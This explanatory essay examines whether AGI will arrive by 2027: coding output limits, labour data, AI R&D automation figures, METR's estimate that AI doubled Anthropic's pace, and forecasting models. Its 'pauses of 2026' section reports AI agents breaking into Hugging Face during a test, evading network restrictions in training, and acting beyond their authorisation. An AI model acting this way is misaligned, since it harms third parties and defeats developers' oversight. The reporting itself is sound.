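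Finished software grows much less than code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had led developers to produce much more code but few more releases. One reason is that writing code is only part of the work. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it with users and fix what breaks. If coding takes up a share c of the time and becomes s times faster, output rises by

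1 / ((1 − c) + c / s)

If coding is 40% of the work and becomes 45 times faster, output rises by a factor of 1.64. Making coding instantaneous would raise that only to 1.67, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. Agents that also reviewed and tested the code would reduce this limit further, and a drop-in worker would remove nearly all of it. On this reasoning, very good coding models that still need people for everything else should lead to a small rise in releases.

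### Young workers

If agents were replacing remote workers, employment should fall first in the jobs that AI does best. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this in the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to that of less exposed workers of the same age. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

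The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, so the decline is not simply the result of technology companies shrinking. It cannot rule out other reasons for hiring fewer beginners in these particular jobs. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, because the decline began around the release of ChatGPT, and almost a year later fewer than 4% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in production. A few early adopters among large employers, or managers who froze hiring because of what they expected AI to do, could explain some of the early decline.

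Other studies up to 2025 found little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1%. The Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier waves of technology, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT's release. A loss of entry-level jobs could be hidden in an average over all workers, so neither result refutes the payroll study. But Danish employers had the same chatbots, which suggests that access to AI alone does not produce the pattern in the American payroll data.

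Even a clear answer would be weak evidence about the date of AGI. Firms can stop hiring beginners because an ordinary coding assistant makes their senior staff faster, and they can keep hiring for years after a drop-in worker becomes available. Aschenbrenner put the wages of white-collar workers worldwide at tens of trillions of dollars a year. The latest run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $131 billion, less than 1% of that. This shows that agents have not yet replaced remote workers in large numbers, but not whether they could. Companies that build the models have the least integration work to do and the most to gain, so a drop-in worker should affect their hiring and output well before its effects appear in a national survey.

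## Whether models can do an AI researcher's work

Aschenbrenner's own test also concerns work done inside the companies that build AI, because he defined AGI by the AI researcher's job. He relied on automated research to make AI capable of other remote work. If automated researchers barely changed the pace of progress, AI could meet his definition while people still did most remote jobs for many years.

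The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether models can take over AI research, not on how well they do other work such as graphic design or accounting.

### The feedback loop

AI companies use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems that build their own successors. The loop has four steps:

1. A developer trains a model that can do AI research and runs many copies of it.
2. The copies find more efficient algorithms and better training methods.
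3. With those methods, the same chips can run more copies or train a more capable model.
4. The larger or better team of copies looks for the next improvement.

Each round adds research capacity, but it also uses up the easier discoveries. Let s be the factor by which the copies' research output grows when algorithmic efficiency doubles, and let d be the factor by which the research needed for each further doubling grows. Then

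time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d / s

Suppose the last doubling of efficiency took 12 months, and twice the efficiency lets the copies do twice as much research, so s is 2. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, d is 1.5, and the next two doublings take 9 months and just under 7. Progress then keeps accelerating until something else limits it. If d is 3, the next two take 18 and 27 months, because progress accelerates only while s is larger than d.

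A shortage of chips could keep s well below 2. Copies of a model have to test their ideas by training other models, so extra copies may spend much of their time waiting for hardware. If doubling efficiency raised research output by only 1.4 times, and d were still 1.5, the next doubling would take almost 13 months and the loop would gradually slow. Better algorithms let some experiments run with less computing power, but the transformer, the largest known algorithmic gain, showed its full advantage only in large training runs.

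A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research once. A company that gives every researcher a good AI assistant might double its rate of progress and then stay at that rate. This can happen long before AI does a researcher's whole job, so a company can speed up without having built AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense.

Nobody has good measurements of s or d. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill wrote that the debate about an explosion in AI progress rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommended experiments as the best way to improve both. Companies have instead begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI already does.

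### The share of research that Claude "leads"

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a way to measure directly how much of an AI researcher's work models can do. It criticises forecasts that extend effective compute, including Aschenbrenner's, because forecasters can only guess how much a model would need to match a top researcher. METR's time horizons also miss much of the job, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear sign of success or failure. Epoch AI therefore listed more than 60 tasks that make up AI research, from deciding what to work on to reporting the findings, and rated each on a scale of automation.

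| Rating | Level | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts of the task under close direction |
| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves |
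| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic uses this scale for its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was autonomous.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its own research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

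Claude was grading work it had helped to do. A grader with the same blind spots as the worker might not notice that a person had fixed the result without saying so. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise without Anthropic's internal records.

The steep rise is also partly due to the rating scale. If Claude was already doing large parts of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could move many of them from "collaborates" to "leads" within a few months. At the "leads" level, a person still has to make the request, correct the work along the way and approve the result, and those may be the hardest parts to automate.

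Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure covers one kind of task. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had already become the bottleneck. As with software releases, the work people still do limits the gain from what AI speeds up.

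### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself and decided that they met the definition.

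Its staff certainly use agents much more than they did. In January the median member of the research organisation relied on them only modestly. By mid-August the median member was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June their total running time had been shorter than the total human working time. But running time measures effort, not results, and an agent that spends a night on a failed experiment still adds more than a workday to the total.

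OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of various lengths. However, in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to intervene at least once. These tasks are shorter than the few-day tasks in the definition of the intern. The results also exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome, so they mostly reflect work that is easy to check.

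OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories and found that every kind of research activity had grown since January, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. Researchers ran more experiments each, but they also had far more chips. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time.

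OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline. According to Fortune (2026), this system would be able to set its own research questions. That is much closer to the job Aschenbrenner had in mind, but OpenAI still describes the system as working under human supervision, so it might not fully do a researcher's job even if OpenAI meets its target.

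### Two rejected papers

Outside researchers have tested whether agents can take an open question and produce an answer worth publishing, which is the part of the job that the companies' figures cover least. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used questions from two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS and not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised or looked up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a model for tables has changed in character.

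Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips for experiments, and web access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers who had spent months on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and typeset the papers. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, most collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own and a few minor results interesting.

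The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those hypotheses. The agent on the persona paper had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The agent on the other paper tried a handful of signals inside the model, found nothing useful and concluded that no such signal would work. One of the original researchers called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas would work, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

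The AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human experts. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats when they needed to rethink the research. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their judgements as rewards for reinforcement learning, and the weakness might shrink quickly. The experiment can't show whether AI reviewers are that reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

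Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But NeurIPS would have rejected the papers for exceeding its page limit before any reviewer read them, and a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models have since replaced both systems. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye answered the title question of Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The agents in the two-paper experiment, however, gave up attractive claims when their own tests contradicted them.

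Agents do much better when a program can score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists cases where agents beat human experts, for example at training small language models quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which AI systems try to reproduce a paper's published results from its code and data. Their scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

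Models' judgement may also be improving. Anthropic compared the next step its models chose in real research sessions with the step the researcher had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to a summary by gentic.news. But choosing one good step is easier than noticing, three days into a project, that the whole approach has failed, and that ability was missing from the rejected papers.

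A lot therefore depends on how much AI development relies on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know. If most progress comes from improving measurable things, such as the speed of training or the quality of data, agents could automate most of it without writing a good paper. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, takes a similar view in his newsletter, Import AI. He concedes there is little evidence that agents can produce paradigm-shifting insights, but he expects them to keep making huge improvements in engineering and thinks this alone would let some firms move much faster.

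### Whether progress has sped up

In May 2026 it was reasonable to doubt that any of this had changed the overall pace of AI progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He pointed out that Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest evidence of a speed-up, was a single model and might have benefited from an unusually large increase in training compute.

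METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since provided much better evidence. For 11 weeks METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated the acceleration at about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

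METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, though it considered that share very uncertain. On those figures, the use of AI alone would have multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7.

The acceleration is hard to see from outside the AI companies. In Epoch AI's index, the best public score rose by a fairly steady 13 points a year from o1 to Claude Fable 5. The index follows the leading model from any company, while METR followed only Anthropic and included three models that the company had finished training between July and October but not released. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration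 surprised many specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR's estimate could be too high for two reasons. The benchmarks mostly cover tasks that are easy to check, and models improve fastest on those tasks. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal year look fast. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* lists both among METR's caveats, along with the possibility that the estimate will prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

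Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In May, METR had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Even if the figure of 12 is right, a twofold acceleration means that most of the extra output did not lead to better models. Time spent waiting for chips, experiments and reviews would have that effect, and would also keep s low in the feedback loop.

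Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's most important finding for the loop was that it saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

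METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It has also disagreed with Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. The doubling is therefore better supported than any company's figures about itself, but it applies to one company and rests on one index.

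The doubling is also far from the loop Aschenbrenner described, in which AI systems doing research by themselves would make a decade of progress in a year or less, a speedup of ten times or more. METR found that people still ran the research and used models mainly as assistants, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

The 1.9-fold figure compares only two periods, so it cannot show whether the pace is still rising. If Anthropic got a one-time gain from good assistants, its models should keep improving at about twice the old rate. If the loop is sustaining itself, each generation should arrive faster than the last, even if the company's chip supply grows no faster than before. METR judged that AI's contribution had grown over the year, which is evidence for a self-sustaining loop, but one year of rapid adoption would look much the same in either case.

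## How forecasters turn the trends into dates

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a measure of ability, its current value, its growth rate and the level that would count as success. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate concerns only the growth rate, yet several forecasters moved their dates within weeks of it.

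### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizon gives the simplest example. If the length of task that a model completes half the time keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

H = H₀ × 2^(t / d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the number of months per doubling. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, about 21 months before Aschenbrenner's deadline. At the average rate since 2019, a doubling about every seven months, there is time for three doublings, and the horizon reaches about 130 hours, or three working weeks. At the rate of recent years, a doubling about every four months, it reaches about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker was meant to finish projects lasting weeks, so on paper it arrives on time at either rate.

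An employer could not leave such a model to work unsupervised, though. If success rates fell with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's did, a model with a 130-hour horizon would finish about 57% of tasks that take a person two weeks, and its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks that take a person about 13 hours or less. For a model with a 600-hour horizon, those figures would be about 77% and 60 hours.

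Retrying a task helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin (2026) relays METR's rule of thumb for tasks at the 50% horizon. Models always complete about a third of them, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. More attempts can only help with the middle group, and someone has to recognise which attempt worked.

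The starting point is uncertain too. Sixteen hours is a minimum, and METR considers any measurement above it unreliable with its current tasks. If the true figure was 32 hours, every later milestone comes four to seven months sooner. But Wiblin notes that someone who already knew the software might, in some cases, need as little as a tenth of the time METR recorded. Dividing the horizon by ten delays the milestones by 13 months at the fast rate and 23 months at the slow one. The figures for the end of 2027 therefore illustrate the arithmetic but are a weak basis for a forecast.

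Extending a short trend can also give absurd results. Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its rate from the first months of 2026, it would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028. By the third quarter, growth had slowed to about 47% a quarter.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast after Aschenbrenner's is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they preferred specific events to vague ones, even though any specific story is less likely to come true. The scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but Lifland's median for a superhuman coder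 was 2030.

The group has since forecast a series of milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Another is the superhuman AI researcher, an AI for which the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Aschenbrenner's AGI, which can fully do an AI researcher's job, falls between these two milestones or close to the second.

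In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had been deriving that date from METR's time horizons, but was unhappy with the method because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

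Uplift is the method the group trusts most. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so the model tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift now, U is the uplift that an automated coder would give, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5 months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028.

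That date depends heavily on an uplift nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the minimum, an estimate from a METR study that METR considered too low. Starting from 1.04, with the other numbers unchanged, gives the spring of 2030. Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at 4 in an April survey, which gives the autumn of 2027. In informal polls that METR reported in October, they put it at about 12 for productivity in general. That would leave less than one doubling to go, although the pace of Anthropic's progress had only doubled by then.

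For the revenue method, the group assumed that the leading company's sales would grow five- to sevenfold a year. Anthropic's growth of 47% a quarter equals 4.7-fold a year, slightly below that range.

All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied. The agreement is a weaker check than it looks, since he chose the inputs for every method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he settled his uplift estimates.

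The group also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and judged in August that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

### One parameter, two decades

Some forecasters who use the time horizon method expect each doubling to come sooner than the last, because they think an agent that can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. This assumption makes little difference to the forecast for next year's horizon but a large difference to the predicted date of a distant milestone, and better data on current models would not settle whether it is right.

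METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model because changing one of its 33 parameters, which controls how doublings speed up, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The table shows the same effect in a much simpler calculation, which starts with a time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 and a first doubling of four months.

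| Horizon required | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | All doublings take four months | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | January 2028 | August 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 100 working years | late 2028 | late 2030 | early 2035 |

The required horizon has little effect on the forecast date if doublings speed up, but a large effect if they slow down. METR's alternative model has eight parameters and predicts that 99% of AI research and development will be automated around 2032. It is easier to understand and check, but it could be wrong if it leaves out a real effect.

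### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts more than the group's own modelling had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the part of the acceleration due to AI put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed development.

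The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Its new forecast relies heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3. A value of 1.3 would mean that AI has barely changed the pace.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and said he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. He also argued that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. The complaint is fair, but outsiders had good reason to trust METR's measurement more than the companies' statements.

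Other people who follow AI closely moved in the same direction. In January, Wiblin would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it would start to become plausible in 2029 or 2030. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and found 2028 plausible, though he still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who works for the US government, wrote in March that dates one to four years away were consistent with existing trends. In November he expected very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause, according to thezvi. These people read one another and the same few reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

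### Surveys, panels and crowds

Large groups of forecasters give much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the largest recent survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164.

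The respondents gave dates 69 years apart for two events that sound alike. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but that alone can hardly explain so large a gap. Sarma and colleagues report that how a question is asked can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The survey also predates reasoning models, so it is poor evidence of what researchers think now.

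In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median respondent saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Half of the 80% falls before the median date, so the experts' answers amount to roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Judging by recent benchmark results, the institute thinks its median expert has been substantially underestimating progress.

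Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026 it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which has to meet a harder standard. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind have shifted from about 50 years away to about five.

| Forecast made | Forecaster and method | Event | Date |
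|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Impacts, survey of researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (2060 a year earlier) |
| 2023 | AI Impacts, survey of researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 (2164 a year earlier) |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, counting OOMs | AI does an AI researcher's job | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, scenario | AI takes over AI research | During 2027 |
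| February 2026 | METR, eight-parameter model | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, time horizons | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than top professionals at all non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same event | 2047, if before 2100 |
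| July 2026 | Wiblin, personal judgement | AI research fully automated | Plausible in 2028 (previously 2029–30) |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, combined predictions | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, model and judgement | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |

Definitions account for part of the spread. An AI that replaces programmers could arrive years before one that replaces lawyers, and the dates for automated coding and AI research are mostly earlier than those for all jobs. But Aschenbrenner wrote that the systems of 2027 would be able to automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about nearly the same thing, the experts' median date was more than 20 years later. The two sides disagree about AI itself, particularly about whether a system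 that automates AI research would quickly learn to do everything else. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different dates from the same data.

### This decade or much later

Aschenbrenner once thought it unreasonable to expect AGI this decade rather than in another, since nobody knows how hard it is to build. He changed his mind because he decided to spread that uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute rather than years. An addendum in Situational Awareness estimates that the 2020s would add more than 10 OOMs, while chips in the best days of Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, improved by 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade.

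Suppose AGI needs between 0 and 12 OOMs more compute than GPT-4 had, with every number of OOMs equally likely. A year that adds one OOM then has about an 8% chance of being the year AGI arrives, and a year that adds a quarter of an OOM has about a 2% chance. AGI is therefore most likely to arrive in the years when compute grows fastest. If that growth stops before AGI arrives, the wait could be long.

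Aschenbrenner gave three reasons why the growth has to slow in the early 2030s:

- **Spending.** A cluster costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion is close to what companies and economies can afford. After that, budgets can grow only about as fast as the economy, which he put at 2% a year.
- **Chips.** Much of the recent gain came from designing chips specifically for AI and from using less precise numbers. Developers can make each of these changes only once.
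- **Algorithms.** Research budgets and staff cannot keep multiplying when most of the people with the right talent already work on AI. He considered this the least certain of the three.

The argument supports a weaker claim than its title, "It's this decade or bust". Aschenbrenner concluded that the single most likely year falls in this decade, which can be true even if AGI will probably come later. In the example, his best guess of 5 OOMs by the end of 2027 gives a 42% chance by then, and 4 OOMs give 33%. These percentages depend heavily on the range from 0 to 12. They also assume that enough effective compute will produce AGI at all, so someone who thinks that AGI needs an unknown discovery has little reason to count OOMs.

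Wiblin also expects a slowdown after about 2030, because AI companies have been growing partly by taking chips and memory from makers of phones, games and ordinary computers, and by then AI companies will be using a huge fraction of the total supply. Automated researchers could offset this by finding better algorithms, but only if the feedback loop between better AI and faster research is strong enough to work without many more chips.

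### What a compute slowdown would do to long horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how such a slowdown would affect METR's trend. They assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that progress in algorithms depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at steady rates for years. Under these assumptions the two growth rates must be proportional:

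future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Suppose compute grew fourfold a year while the horizon doubled every seven months. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, compute doubles half as often, so the horizon doubles every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family are trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. The horizon rose with compute along similar straight lines on a logarithmic scale, across about four orders of magnitude. The researchers did not consider the test decisive, because it covered only two families and the largest models fell slightly below the line.

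The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays the arrival of an agent that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the tasks agents can complete at that rate are much shorter, so more of the growth in task length has to take place after the slowdown.

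Models have since improved faster than the trend Whitfill and colleagues started from. The 50% horizon was 16 hours in the spring of 2026. It would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, in mid-2027 at the fast rate and in the spring of 2028 at the slow one, too early for a slowdown in 2028 to delay it much. The 80% horizon, if it was about a tenth as long, would reach a month between mid-2028 and early 2030, so a slowdown could still delay it.

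The calculation also assumes that a shortage of researchers, human or artificial, does not limit progress. This rules out a feedback loop that runs on better software alone. METR found that Anthropic sped up mostly because of AI use rather than faster growth in compute. This counts against the assumption, although the evidence covers one company for about a year.

### The pauses of 2026

Aschenbrenner lists ways the forecast could fail, including a shortage of data, disappointing unhobbling and a break in the long trends. He does not list a developer deciding to stop, which happened several times in 2026.

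In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

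On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

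So far these delays have lasted weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. In *AI #197*, thezvi found it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. OpenAI rated Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI, according to *2027* in the personal newsletter therandomarchivist.

Cancelling a release does not necessarily delay AGI as Aschenbrenner defines it, since a company can use a model for research without selling it. Stopping training or tool use delays it more directly, because agents need tools to run experiments. A company can still prepare the next run while it waits, so a two-week pause may delay progress by less than two weeks.

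Longer pauses are possible. Wiblin's programme notes cite a statement, signed by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI developers, that calls for an international effort to build the tools needed to manage the pace of development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published two essays on the subject. AI Futures Project decided in August to forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Its dates leave out any pause, so anyone who expects a serious one would need to add the delay.

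### The sceptics

Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a model trained mostly on text does not learn how the physical world behaves, and so cannot plan as people and animals do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks trained this way stay unreliable however large they get, and that AGI will need other methods as well. He disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026).

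Aschenbrenner answered the skeptics by pointing to their failed predictions. He wrote in Situational Awareness that LeCun had predicted in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would be unable to reason about physical interactions, which GPT-4 could do a year later. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each overcame limits that Marcus had identified in the previous model. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams before 2029, but GPT-4 got an A two months later.

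This record is a good reason to distrust predictions that models will never do some particular task. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because important problems may remain even after every named one is solved. Reasoning training was a new method, so Marcus could cite it to support his view that larger models were not enough.

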